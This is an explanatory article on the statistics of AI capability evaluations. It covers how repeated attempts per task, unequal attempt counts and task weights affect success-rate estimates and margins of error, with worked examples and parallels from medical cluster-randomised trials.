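# Unequal attempts per task and unequal task weights in AI capability estimates

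## Why is the number of attempts not the amount of evidence?

A capability evaluation measures what an AI model can do by giving it a set of tasks, called the suite, and checking the results. Tasks might include repairing a program, breaking into a test server or turning a messy data file into a clean table. Language models pick their words partly at random, so a model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Evaluators therefore often run each task several times. An attempt is one run of the model on one task, scored pass or fail. The evaluation produces a count of attempts and a count of successes for each task.

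Evaluators usually summarize that record as a success rate with a margin of error. Decisions can rest on this summary. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reports that regulators have begun to treat safety evaluations as the main evidence for oversight. Unequal attempts and unequal weights are both common, and both change what the rate means and how precise it is. Some tasks get more attempts than others because evaluators stop early or runs crash. Some tasks count for more in the final score because they matter more to a particular threat, such as a cyberattack. Both complicate a simpler problem: attempts on one task largely repeat each other, even when every task has the same number of attempts and the same weight.

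### Attempts on the same task

*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) tested each model on fifteen tasks, with five attempts at each, and used a program to check the files the model produced. One small model passed 58 of its 75 attempts, or 77.3%. If those attempts were independent, a standard 95% interval (a range built to contain the true rate in 95 of 100 repetitions) would run from about 67% to 85%. The published interval is nearly twice as wide, from 57.3% to 93.3%. To calculate it, the researchers drew fifteen tasks at random from the original fifteen, allowing repeats, kept all five attempts at each drawn task, recomputed the pass rate, and did this 10,000 times. Across the models tested, intervals that treated attempts as independent were typically about 1.5 times narrower, and the researchers chose not to use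 them.

Ten attempts on one task can provide less evidence about a model's average success rate than one attempt on each of ten tasks. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time on half of a large collection of tasks and 10% of the time on the other half, so its average rate is 50%. One attempt on each of ten randomly chosen tasks gives results that behave like ten coin flips. Ten attempts on one randomly chosen task will produce about nine successes or about one, which gives an estimate near 90% or near 10%. Those ten attempts measure that task quite well but provide almost no information about the others, so the interval around the average rate should be wider than if the attempts were spread over ten tasks.

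Real results can be more lopsided than this. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model's four later runs all had the same result as its first on 79.7% of the problems, either all passes or all failures.

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, puts a number on this resemblance. Let p_i be the model's true probability of success on task i. Two kinds of variation make up the total variance of a single attempt on a randomly drawn task: the variance of p_i from task to task, σ_b², and the average randomness that remains within a task, σ_w², which is the mean of p_i(1 − p_i). The intraclass correlation is the between-task share:

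ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

ρ equals the correlation between two attempts on the same task, if we treat tasks as draws from a larger population. It is 0 if every task has the same success probability, and 1 if the model always passes some tasks and always fails the rest. In the imaginary collection above, the success probabilities are 0.4 above or below their mean, so σ_b² is 0.4² = 0.16. Since σ_w² is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, ρ is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.64.

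From ρ follows the cost of repetition. The design effect is the variance of an estimate divided by the variance that the same number of independent, equally weighted attempts would give. When every task has m attempts and the same weight, and the tasks stand for a larger population, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The survey statistician Leslie Kish set out this formula in 1965 for polls that interview several people from one household or district. Each attempt shares its task with m − 1 others, and each of those adds ρ to the design effect, which is the ratio of the actual variance to the variance if all attempts were independent. The effective sample size is the number of attempts divided by the design effect. With ρ = 0.64 and m = 10, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.64 = 6.76. Ten attempts on one task provide as much evidence as about 1.5 independent attempts, whereas one attempt on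 each of ten tasks provides as much as ten. A hundred attempts spread evenly over ten tasks provide as much as about 15.

Further attempts on the same task soon stop helping, because the effective sample size per task cannot exceed 1/ρ, which here is about 1.6. The same 1/ρ limit applies when a language model judge rates one item repeatedly. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item on one benchmark were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings, depending on the model and prompt.

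Margins of error grow with the square root of the design effect, and some papers call that square root the design effect. Zhou and colleagues report a design effect of 1.99, which is the factor by which the interval widens. They found a median ρ of 0.744, with values from 0.59 to 0.95 among individual models. At the median, the variance ratio is 1 + 4 × 0.744, or about 3.98, so a model's 495 runs were worth roughly 124 independent ones.

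These correlations are very high by the standards of other fields. A worked example in *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, which covers medical trials that assign whole groups of people to treatments, uses a ρ of 0.01. With that ρ, having ten people per group raises the variance by only 9% compared with independent observations, and doubling it takes about a hundred. AI evaluations tend to have few attempts per task but a large ρ, so the variance is already noticeably higher by the second or third attempt.

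The size of ρ depends on the model and the suite. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports values based mostly on 64 attempts per question. They range from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of questions that call for reasoning and tool use, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests the retrieval of facts from several documents. The lowest value was for GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, of which it answered only 6.6% correctly. The correction for ρ is easy to miss, and one of the paper's own formulas omits it. That formula calculates the standard error (the standard deviation of an estimate) by dividing by the total number of attempts, as if all were independent. With 64 attempts per question and a ρ of 0.6, this would make the margin of error for a wider population of questions about six times too small. A later formula correctly separates the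 variance between questions from the variance between attempts at the same question.

The sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, also affects ρ. Zhou and colleagues used a low temperature of 0.3 and point out that σ_w² approaches zero as the temperature does, which drives ρ toward 1. More tasks of middling difficulty would lower ρ. A value of ρ borrowed from another evaluation is therefore a guess for planning, and an evaluator with at least two attempts per task can estimate ρ from the new evaluation.

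Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the arithmetic on grade-school mathematics problems built from templates, each of which yields many variants of one problem. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across draws of problems. When the 100 problems were ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Intervals that assumed independence stayed almost the same width, and on the ten-template draws a nominal 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time. The simple formula, with ρ estimated on other questions, predicted that the standard deviation would grow 2.8-fold, but on held-out questions it grew 3.5-fold. Most of the gap arose because the 100-template draws used up a large part of a limited stock of templates and so varied less than the formula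 assumes. Qiu grouped problems by template, which is one level above grouping attempts by task. Tasks with a common origin can overlap in the same way, and a correction for repeated attempts alone will miss that.

### Clustered standard errors

An evaluator can also allow for the resemblance between attempts at the same task without estimating ρ, by using the clustered standard error. Miller (2024) gave an early account of this method for language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, taking it from the social sciences. Miller's main case was groups of related questions, such as several questions about one passage, but the group can also be a task. The evaluator then subtracts the overall success rate from the score of each attempt (1 or 0), adds up the differences within each task, and squares each task's total. The next steps are to sum the squares over all tasks, divide by the square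 of the total number of attempts, and take the square root. Apart from a negligible correction, the result is Miller's clustered standard error.

If attempts on a task tend to land on the same side of the average, their differences from it add up and the squared totals are large, but if they scatter, the differences cancel and the clustered standard error reduces to the ordinary one. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, about three times the ordinary one of 0.44.

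When a model answers the same question several times, Miller warns against computing a standard error from all the pooled answers, and recommends averaging the answers to each question before comparing questions. Inspect, a common evaluation tool, likewise combines repeated attempts within each task before it combines tasks, according to Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations*. With few tasks, however, this method tends to give margins of error that are too small. García-Carrasco and colleagues call their own intervals approximate because their fifteen tasks supply only fifteen groups.

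### A fixed suite or a population of tasks

So far we have treated the tasks as representing a larger population, but an evaluator may care only about the tasks in the suite. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, calls performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance across the wider set of similar questions "generalized accuracy". The two require different uncertainty calculations.

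Suppose the suite itself is the target. The evaluator wants the success rate that endless attempts on these same tasks would reveal, and chance enters only through the attempts. Let m_i be the number of attempts on task i, and let the task weight W_i be that task's share of the final score, so that the shares sum to 1. The observed success rate on task i has variance p_i(1 − p_i)/m_i. Multiplying a rate by W_i multiplies its variance by W_i², and the variances of independent tasks add up. The variance of the weighted success rate is therefore

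Σ W_i² p_i(1 − p_i)/m_i

with the sum running over all tasks in the suite. This holds for any weights and for unequal numbers of attempts, provided that attempts on a task are independent of each other once p_i is given, and that the results did not influence how many attempts the task received. Because the evaluator does not know p_i, the observed rate p̂_i has to take its place. Using p̂_i(1 − p̂_i)/(m_i − 1) for each task's variance corrects the downward bias of plain substitution. It requires at least two attempts on every task.

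If the tasks stand for a population, the luck of which tasks entered the suite adds a further term, σ_b² Σ W_i², as long as the weights have no connection with difficulty. For T tasks of equal weight with m attempts each, the whole variance becomes

σ_b²/T + σ_w²/(Tm)

This is the equal-attempts design effect in another form. More attempts per task shrink the second term and leave σ_b²/T where it was.

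Whether the target is a fixed set of problems or the population of similar problems can matter more than any refinement of the formulas. Zhou and colleagues computed both intervals from the same runs. For GPT-4.1, which passed 59.6% of its runs, the interval was 4.1 points wide for the fixed set of 99 problems and 18.2 points wide for the population. Pooling the 495 runs as if they were independent gave an interval 8.6 points wide. Across models, the pooled interval was about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set. It is too wide for the fixed set because pooling treats stable differences in difficulty as chance variation. For a fixed suite with equal attempts and weights, the design effect is 1 − ρ, which is below 1, so repeated attempts on known tasks give more precision than the same number of independent draws.

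Most claims about dangerous capabilities extend to tasks outside the suite, since an attacker will not confine a model to the evaluator's tasks. That favours the population interval, but this interval assumes that tasks are drawn at random from a population, which evaluators seldom do. Zhou and colleagues took the newest problems on a website and call the population reading of their data an idealisation. A fixed-suite interval avoids that assumption and suits an evaluation whose tasks are themselves the steps of concern, but it does not include uncertainty about tasks outside the suite.

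### Two examples

Two small invented evaluations will serve for the calculations that follow.

| Example | Number of tasks | Attempts on each | Successes on each | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 1 | left open |
| A | 5 | 10 | 0 | left open |
| B | 16 | 10 | left open | 1 |
| B | 4 | 10 | left open | 6 |

Example A has ten tasks and 60 attempts, with five successes. Fifty of the attempts went to the five tasks that the model never passed. An evaluator who stopped each task at its first success or after ten failures could get these counts, but crashed runs could also produce them. The model's success rate depends heavily on which average the evaluator takes.

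Example B has twenty tasks with ten attempts on each, 200 in all, so only the weights cause a problem. An evaluator has judged four of the tasks six times as relevant to a threat as each of the other sixteen. Weights of 6 for those four and 1 for the others add up to 40, so each of the four has a share W_i of 0.15 and each of the sixteen has a share of 0.025. Sixty percent of the final score therefore depends on 40 of the 200 attempts. This makes the score less precise, and another of Kish's formulas gives the size of the loss.

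## Which success rate is being estimated?

In Example A the model passed five of its 60 attempts, so the pooled rate (all successes divided by all attempts) is 8.3%. It passed half its attempts on five of the tasks and none on the other five, so the task-average rate (the mean of the ten per-task success rates) is 25%. Both figures are correct, and they differ by a factor of three because they estimate different quantities.

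The task-average rate estimates the model's chance of passing one attempt at a task picked at random from the suite. The pooled rate estimates its chance of passing when tasks come up as often as they did in the evaluation. In Example A, each task the model never passed had five times as many attempts as each task it sometimes passed. Machine learning papers often call the pooled rate the micro-average and the task-average rate the macro-average.

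The pooled rate and the task-average rate are equal when every task has the same number of attempts, m. With T tasks, dividing the total number of successes by Tm gives the same result as dividing each task's successes by m and averaging over the tasks. For example, the highest-scoring local model that García-Carrasco and colleagues tested passed all five attempts on fourteen tasks and four of five on the fifteenth. Its pooled rate is 74/75 and its task-average rate is 14.8/15, both 98.7%.

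Many evaluations plan the same number of attempts for every task but end up with unequal numbers. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) ran 432 experimental settings five times each but calculated scores only from the runs that finished. Some tests produce unequal numbers by design. In CALVIN, as *RoboSeed* (2026) describes it, a robot works through chains of five subtasks and a failure ends the chain, so the number of attempts at a subtask depends on how often the robot passed the earlier ones. *RoboSeed* uses the per-task rates from CALVIN only as diagnostics, and its main score is the average number of subtasks completed per chain.

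### Task weights and attempt weights

Both averages are special cases of one estimator. With p̂_i again the observed success rate on task i and W_i its weight, the weighted success rate is

Σ W_i p̂_i

Now let y_ij be 1 if attempt j on task i passed and 0 if it failed. Since p̂_i is the sum of the y_ij for that task divided by m_i, the weighted rate is also

Σ_i Σ_j (W_i/m_i) y_ij

Each attempt on task i therefore carries the weight W_i/m_i, an equal share of the task's weight. The task's weight stays the same however many attempts it receives. In the table, n is the total number of attempts and r_i is a score for how relevant task i is to a threat.

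| Rate | Task weight W_i | Weight of each attempt | Value in Example A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | m_i/n | 1/n | 8.3% |
| Task-average | 1/T | 1/(T m_i) | 25% |
| Threat-weighted | r_i/Σr_i | r_i/(m_i Σr_i) | 0% to 50%, depending on r_i |

In the task-average rate for Example A, each attempt has a weight of 0.05 if its task had two attempts and 0.01 if its task had ten. Pooling weights all 60 attempts equally, so the five tasks that the model never passed get 83% of the total weight. Any weighted rate for this example is half the combined weight of the five tasks that the model sometimes passed, so a threat-weighted rate could be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

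In Example B, every task has the same number of attempts, so the pooled and task-average rates are equal, but the threat-weighted rate can still differ. Suppose the model passes 20% of attempts on each of the four heavily weighted tasks and 60% on each of the other sixteen. The task-average rate is 52%. The four tasks hold 60% of the threat weight, so the threat-weighted rate is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 60%, or 36%.

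A task weight can also represent how often a task comes up in use. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% of the time on another. If the first task makes up three quarters of the work and the second makes up the rest, the agent's success rate on that work is 35%, whereas equal weights would give 50%. They add that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

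Evaluators face the same choice when tasks come in groups. *RoboAware* (2026) covers 1,000 attempts, ten on each task, from three suites of unequal size. Pooling them gives each task equal weight, while averaging the three suite rates gives each suite equal weight, and the paper labels which average it uses. *ARISE* (2026) pools 87 tasks from eight domains, so a domain with more tasks counts for more. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 242 programming problems spread over fifteen larger tasks, and averaged within each task first to stop tasks with more problems from dominating. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a test of social behaviour in games, applies fixed weights to the model's mean score against each type of opponent, so playing more games against one type does not change that type's weight.

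### Informative cluster size

The averages differ only if tasks get unequal numbers of attempts and those numbers are related to the tasks' success rates. Statisticians call this relationship informative cluster size, where a cluster is any group of related observations. Here, each task is a cluster and its size is m_i.

In a standard example, patients with fewer teeth tend to have teeth in worse condition (Seaman, Pavlou and Copas, 2014, *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative*). An average over all teeth looks healthier than an average over patients because patients with healthy mouths contribute more teeth. Early stopping in an AI evaluation has the reverse effect because the hardest tasks collect the most attempts, so the pooled rate makes the model look weaker.

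For any set of results, the size of the gap follows from a short calculation. The pooled rate is the mean of m_i p̂_i over tasks, divided by the mean of m_i. The mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the covariance, so

pooled rate − task-average rate = r × CV × SD

where r is the correlation across tasks between the number of attempts and the observed success rate, CV is the coefficient of variation of the numbers of attempts (their standard deviation divided by their mean), and SD is the standard deviation of the per-task success rates. In Example A the numbers of attempts have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 4, the success rates have a standard deviation of 0.25, and the correlation is −1. The gap is −1 × 0.67 × 0.25, or about −16.7 percentage points.

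The standard deviation of rates between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.5, so the gap cannot exceed half the CV. If half the tasks have five attempts and half have four, the CV is 0.11 and the two rates differ by at most 5.6 percentage points, regardless of why attempts are missing.

Statisticians have developed methods for estimating the equal-cluster average (Seaman, Pavlou and Copas, 2014, *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size*). In 2001 Hoffman, Sen and Weinberg proposed within-cluster resampling. The analyst draws one observation at random from each cluster, analyses that dataset, repeats the process many times and averages the results. In Example A, each draw would contain ten attempts, with 2.5 successes on average, so the method recovers the task-average rate of 25%. In 2003 Williamson, Datta and Satten showed that weighting each observation by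 one over its cluster's size gives the same answer in large samples with much less computation. That weight is the attempt weight W_i/m_i with every task weighted equally. The review describes the target as a typical member of a typical cluster, in contrast to all members, and notes that either may be of interest.

Medical trials that assign whole hospitals or schools to a treatment have the same two averages. In *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022) imagine a treatment that has an effect of 5 in three clusters of ten people and an effect of 1 in three clusters of 100. The effect averages 1.4 over participants and 3 over clusters. They argue that investigators should choose the estimand, the quantity a study sets out to estimate, to suit the trial's purpose. For a hospital programme meant to reduce deaths, the participant average matters most because it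 gives the effect on the whole population of patients. For a programme meant to change how doctors prescribe antibiotics, an average over doctors may also be of interest.

Evidence that this matters in actual trials is suggestive. Kahan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials*, reanalysed a trial of blood transfusion in six hospitals and found that the two averages differed by more than 10% for five of 17 outcomes. With so few hospitals the confidence intervals were wide, and they concluded only that informative cluster size may be the reason. Kahan, Blette and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials*, reanalysed a larger trial, with 2,449 children in 31 clusters. For one side effect, the odds ratio between the two arms was 1.65 (p = 0.04) when participants had equal weight and 1.38 (p = 0.17) when clusters did,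 so only the first was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Even so, a test for a difference between small and large clusters was inconclusive. In AI evaluations, the link between the number of attempts and the result can be much stronger than the link between cluster size and outcome in these trials, because a rule that stops each task at its first success ties the two together directly.

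An evaluator can also end up with different weights without choosing them. Mixed-effects models, a common regression method for grouped data, weight each cluster in proportion to m_i/(1 + (m_i − 1)ρ), where ρ is the intraclass correlation. With ρ = 0 this gives the pooled rate, and with ρ = 1 it gives the task-average rate. With ρ = 0.64, the estimate for Example A would be 22.6%. Kahan and colleagues object that the target then depends on the data, since ρ changes with the outcome under study. In AI evaluation ρ also changes from model to model, so two models with identical numbers of attempts would have different task weights. There is no simple threshold for deciding when the problem can be ignored. Answering questions for the US health research agency NIH, Kahan said the effect depends on how much cluster sizes vary, how much large and small clusters differ, and ρ.

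### Choosing between the averages

The pooled rate is the right target when the number of attempts on each task reflects how often that task comes up. If an evaluator draws a thousand requests at random from a log of real use, common tasks appear many times, and m_i/n estimates task i's share of the work. Pooling is also reasonable when the numbers of attempts differ for reasons unrelated to the chance of success, such as a power cut that interrupts runs at random. The pooled and task-average rates then have the same target, and the evaluator can choose the more precise one.

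That second condition needs checking because a time limit removes more attempts from long tasks, which may also be the hard ones. Losing attempts at random can also distort the estimates if attempts on a task are not interchangeable, as Seaman and colleagues show with a small example. In an AI evaluation version of that example, each task has two planned attempts, and the model always fails the first and passes the second, perhaps because it keeps notes. If a random half of the tasks lose their second attempt, the task-average rate is 1/4 and the pooled rate is 1/3. With no attempts missing, both would have been 1/2.

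In most capability evaluations, the number of attempts per task depends on budgets, crashes and stopping rules, so pooling the attempts lets these factors determine which success rate is being estimated. If the evaluator in Example A made 40 more attempts on each of the five unpassed tasks and all of them failed, the pooled rate would drop from 8.3% to 5/260, or 1.9%. The task-average rate would still be 25%. The model would be no less capable, since it would still pass half its attempts on the other five tasks. If the capability is dangerous, this error makes the model look safer than it is.

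Pooling attempts across tasks is a bigger problem when comparing models, because it can reverse their ranking. Suppose model X passes 9 of 10 attempts on an easy task and 15 of 50 on a hard one, while model Y passes 40 of 50 on the easy task and 2 of 10 on the hard one. X is ten percentage points better on both tasks, yet its pooled rate is 40% and Y's is 70%. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison reverses when groups are combined in different proportions. Averaging the task rates gives 60% for X and 50% for Y, which is the right order because each task has the same weight for both models.

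The task-average rate is the better default unless someone has a reason to weight tasks differently. But it depends on how the suite's designers divided the work. Splitting one task into three triples its weight relative to the other tasks, and ten variants of one problem count as ten tasks. Equal weighting also gives a trivial step the same weight as a decisive one.

A threat-weighted rate addresses that last problem, but it relies on someone's judgement of what is relevant. Experts may disagree about the weights, and reporting the rate under each expert's weights can show how much the disagreement affects the result. Weighting does not suit every threat, however. If an attack requires four steps and a model always completes three of them but never the fourth, an equally weighted average is 75% even though the model cannot carry out the attack. The per-task rates are more informative there.

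### Fixing the weights before the results

Whichever average evaluators choose, they should set the weights before they see any results. In Example A, the choice of weights can produce any headline figure up to 50%, so an evaluator who already knows which tasks the model passed can choose weights that give a preferred figure. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because it is easy to find reasons why the tasks a model passed were the important ones.

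The resulting bias can be large. Suppose that in Example B the model's true success rate is 50% on all twenty tasks. With any weights fixed in advance, the estimate averages 50%. If the evaluator gives the four heavy weights to the tasks with the highest observed rates, those four will average about 71% by luck alone, and the weighted rate will be about 60%. The variance formula for weighted rates does not account for this bias, because it treats the W_i as constants.

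Pooling breaks the same rule whenever results influence the number of attempts. Pooling gives task i a weight of m_i/n, so if evaluators stop a task early because the model passed it, the pass reduces that task's weight. Fixed weights remove this effect, but stopping on success also biases the per-task rates, and no choice of W_i can correct that bias.

An evaluator can commit to the weights by publishing them with the suite, along with a rule for tasks with no scored attempts. If the evaluator also publishes the number of attempts and successes for each task, readers who prefer other weights can calculate their own rate, which they cannot do from a total such as "5 out of 60".

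## How much precision do unequal attempts cost?

Fixing the weights in advance determines which success rate an evaluation estimates, but the margin of error still depends on how the attempts are divided among the tasks. Example A divides 60 attempts unevenly among ten tasks. Dividing the same 60 attempts evenly, with six per task, would give a more precise estimate. The size of the improvement depends on which average the evaluator reports.

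The calculations assume that the evaluator fixed the number of attempts on each task without regard to the results, and that this number is unrelated to the task's difficulty. In Example A, these assumptions would hold if the evaluator drew lots before the first run to decide which five tasks would get two attempts and which would get ten. A rule that ends a task at its first success breaks both assumptions. The calculations also assume, as before, that the tasks represent a larger population.

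### The pooled rate

Let σ² be the variance of a single attempt on a randomly drawn task. The variance of the total number of successes is the sum of the variances of all n attempts, plus the covariance of every ordered pair of attempts. Two attempts on the same task have covariance ρσ², and two attempts on different tasks have none. Task i contains m_i(m_i − 1) ordered pairs, so the total has variance σ²[n + ρΣm_i(m_i − 1)]. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the pooled rate, and n independent attempts would give σ²/n. The ratio of the two is the design effect:

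1 + (Σm_i²/n − 1)ρ

The mean of the squared m_i equals m̄²(1 + CV²), where m̄ is the mean number of attempts per task and CV is their coefficient of variation. Σm_i²/n is therefore (1 + CV²)m̄, and the design effect becomes

1 + [(1 + CV²)m̄ − 1]ρ

Eldridge, Ashby and Kerry (2006) proposed this formula in *Sample size for cluster randomized trials* as a simple way to plan medical trials with groups of unequal size. Kristunas, Smith and Gray (2017) point out in *An imbalance in cluster sizes does not lead to notable loss* that Manatunga and colleagues had also given it. The formula has the same form as the one for equal attempts, with (1 + CV²)m̄ in place of m. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) calls that quantity the size-biased mean. If we pick one attempt at random from the whole evaluation, the size-biased mean is the expected number of attempts on its task. It exceeds m̄ because a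 random attempt is more likely to come from a task with many attempts.

In Example A, m̄ is 6 and CV is 4/6, so the size-biased mean is 8.67. With ρ = 0.5, which is well inside the range Mustahsan and colleagues measured on AI agents, the design effect is 1 + 7.67 × 0.5 = 4.83, and the effective sample size is 60/4.83, or 12.4. Six attempts on every task would give a design effect of 3.5 and an effective sample size of 17.1. The uneven split raises the variance by 38% and widens the margin of error by about 18%.

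An evaluator who puts the plain mean number of attempts into the equal-attempts formula will miss this loss and report an effective sample size of 17.1. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, warn that using the mean group size underestimates the required sample, while using the largest may be overly conservative. In Example A, using the largest number of attempts, 10, would give 10.9.

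Extra attempts can even reduce the precision of a pooled estimate. Suppose the evaluator in Example A discarded eight attempts from each of the five heavily attempted tasks, leaving two on every task. The effective sample size would rise from 12.4 to 13.3, although only 20 of the 60 attempts would remain. Adding ten attempts to each of those five tasks instead would lower it to 11.4, because each extra attempt gives its task a larger share of the pooled rate and the estimate depends more on those five tasks. Kerry and Bland (2001), in *Unequal cluster sizes for trials in English and Welsh general practice*, found the same problem in medical trials. When they weighted medical practices by size and the practices had many participants, recruiting more patients to the large practices lowered the chance of detecting a real effect.

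Eldridge and colleagues concluded that planners can ignore unequal group sizes when the CV is below 0.23, according to Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021), who reviewed 79 papers in *Methods for dealing with unequal cluster sizes in cluster randomized trials*. The formula bears this out. Dividing the design effect for unequal attempts by the one for equal attempts gives

1 + CV² × m̄ρ/(1 − ρ + m̄ρ)

The last fraction cannot exceed 1, so unequal attempts can multiply the variance of the pooled rate by at most 1 + CV². With a CV of 0.23, that is 5.3% more variance, or a margin of error 2.6% wider. The limit does not depend on ρ or m̄, so it applies to AI evaluations as well as to medicine, where ρ is usually far smaller.

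When runs are lost occasionally and at random, the CV usually stays under the threshold. If an evaluator plans five attempts per task and one run in ten fails to produce a score, for reasons unrelated to the task, the CV will be about 0.15. Assigning attempts to tasks entirely at random has a larger effect when there are few per task. With an average of five, the CV is about 0.45, which could increase the variance by up to 20%.

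### The task-average rate

The observed success rate on task i has a variance of ρσ² from differences between tasks, plus (1 − ρ)σ²/m_i from chance within the task. The task-average rate adds up T such rates and divides by T, so its variance is the sum of theirs divided by T²:

(σ²/T) × [(1 − ρ)/m_h + ρ]

Here m_h is the harmonic mean of the numbers of attempts, which is T divided by the sum of the 1/m_i. *Generalized Deep Regression for Repeated Measurements* (2026) also uses the harmonic mean to describe measurement noise when every unit has equal weight. Since n = Tm̄, comparing this variance with σ²/n gives the design effect:

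m̄[(1 − ρ)/m_h + ρ]

Both design effects are special cases of a formula for arbitrary weights.

In Example A, five tasks contribute 1/2 each to the sum of the 1/m_i and five contribute 1/10 each, for a total of 3. This makes m_h 3.33, compared with an ordinary mean of 6. With ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 6 × (0.15 + 0.5) = 3.9 and the effective sample size is 15.4. That is higher than the 12.4 for the pooled rate but lower than the 17.1 for equal attempts.

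Tasks with only one or two attempts reduce precision the most, because the average gives them as much weight as any other task while their own rates are much noisier. Adding a second attempt to a task halves its within-task variance, while adding an eleventh removes only about a hundredth of the variance that a single attempt would have. In Example A, the five tasks with two attempts account for a sixth of the attempts but five sixths of the within-task variance. One more attempt on each of these five would raise the effective sample size from 15.4 to 16.4, while spreading the same five attempts over the other tasks would raise it by less than 0.1.

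Keeping the CV below 0.23 does not limit the loss of precision in the task-average rate in the same way. If nineteen tasks have ten attempts each and a twentieth has only one, the CV is just 0.21, but the harmonic mean is 6.9 against an ordinary mean of 9.55. With ρ = 0.1, the variance would be 19% higher than if the same total were spread evenly. With ρ = 0.5, the increase is under 4%, because differences between tasks then account for most of the variance. An evaluator who reports a task average should therefore check the harmonic mean as well as the CV.

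Unequal attempts reduce the precision of this average more when it is meant to describe only the tasks in the suite, because noise within tasks is then the only source of error. If that noise is similar on every task, the average in Example A is as precise as one based on 3.33 attempts per task. Its variance is 1.8 times what six attempts per task would give, and its margin of error is 34% wider.

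### How the ordering depends on ρ

Which average is more precise depends on how similar attempts on the same task are. The table gives effective sample sizes for the 60 attempts in Example A and for 60 attempts spread evenly across tasks.

| ρ | Pooled rate | Task-average rate | Six attempts on every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
| 0.1 | 34.0 | 27.0 | 40.0 |
| 0.25 | 20.6 | 21.1 | 26.7 |
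| 0.5 | 12.4 | 15.4 | 17.1 |
| 0.75 | 8.9 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

When ρ is 0, all attempts are independent, even those on the same task, so the pooled rate loses no precision. The task average is less precise because it gives an attempt on a lightly attempted task five times the weight of an attempt elsewhere. When ρ is 1, repeat attempts on a task add no information, so ten tasks provide ten pieces of evidence. The task average loses no precision in this case because it weights them equally, while the pooled rate is less precise because it gives five of them five times the weight of the others.

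The two averages are equally precise when

ρ/(1 − ρ) = (m̄/m_h − 1)/(m̄CV²)

For Example A, this gives a crossing point of about ρ = 0.23, which matches the CV threshold only by coincidence. When attempt counts differ only slightly, the crossing point is close to 1/(m̄ + 1), or about 0.17 for an average of five attempts. Tasks with a single attempt raise it. If the lighter tasks in Example A had one attempt each instead of two, the crossing point would be 0.35.

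Most of the values of ρ that Mustahsan and colleagues found were 0.5 or more, and at those values the task-average rate is usually more precise than the pooled rate. An evaluator who chooses the task-average rate because the pooled rate depends on the schedule of attempts will therefore rarely get a wider margin of error.

### Minimum-variance weights

Neither average is the most precise that the data allow. To minimise the variance of a weighted average of independent estimates, each estimate should have a weight inversely proportional to its own variance. The observed rate on task i has variance σ²[1 + (m_i − 1)ρ]/m_i, so the best weights are proportional to

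m_i/[1 + (m_i − 1)ρ]

This expression is also the effective sample size of the attempts on task i alone, and summing it over tasks gives the effective sample size of the whole evaluation. In Example A with ρ = 0.5, a task with two attempts contributes 1.33 and a task with ten contributes 1.82, so five of each add up to 15.8. A task with ten attempts gets 11.5% of the total weight and a task with two gets 8.5%, a much smaller difference than in the pooled rate, where they get 16.7% and 3.3%.

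Mixed-effects models apply these weights, which favour the tasks with more attempts. This changes the quantity estimated if those tasks are easier or harder than the rest. In Example A, the gain in precision is too small to justify that risk. Moving from equal weights to minimum-variance weights raises the effective sample size from 15.4 to 15.8, which cuts the standard error from about 11.0 percentage points to 10.9, but it also moves the estimate from 25% to 21.2%. That shift is harmless noise if the lots really did decide the numbers of attempts. Otherwise, the evaluator has reduced the standard error by a tenth of a point and changed the quantity estimated by several points.

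The weights also require a value for ρ, which is hard to estimate from a few attempts per task. Mustahsan and colleagues report that their estimates settled after 8 to 16 attempts per question on structured tasks, but needed at least 32 on complex reasoning. A wrong value of ρ makes the weights less efficient, though it does not bias the result when the number of attempts per task is unrelated to difficulty. Two evaluators who guess different values of ρ would also get different success rates from the same results.

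### Losses in medical trials

Medical statisticians have studied unequal groups for decades because hospitals and general practices rarely recruit the same number of patients. Eldridge and colleagues cite a review of 200 trials in which two thirds of the recruitment strategies made unequal groups inevitable. They expected a CV of about 0.65 for many trials in UK general practices, close to the 0.67 in Example A.

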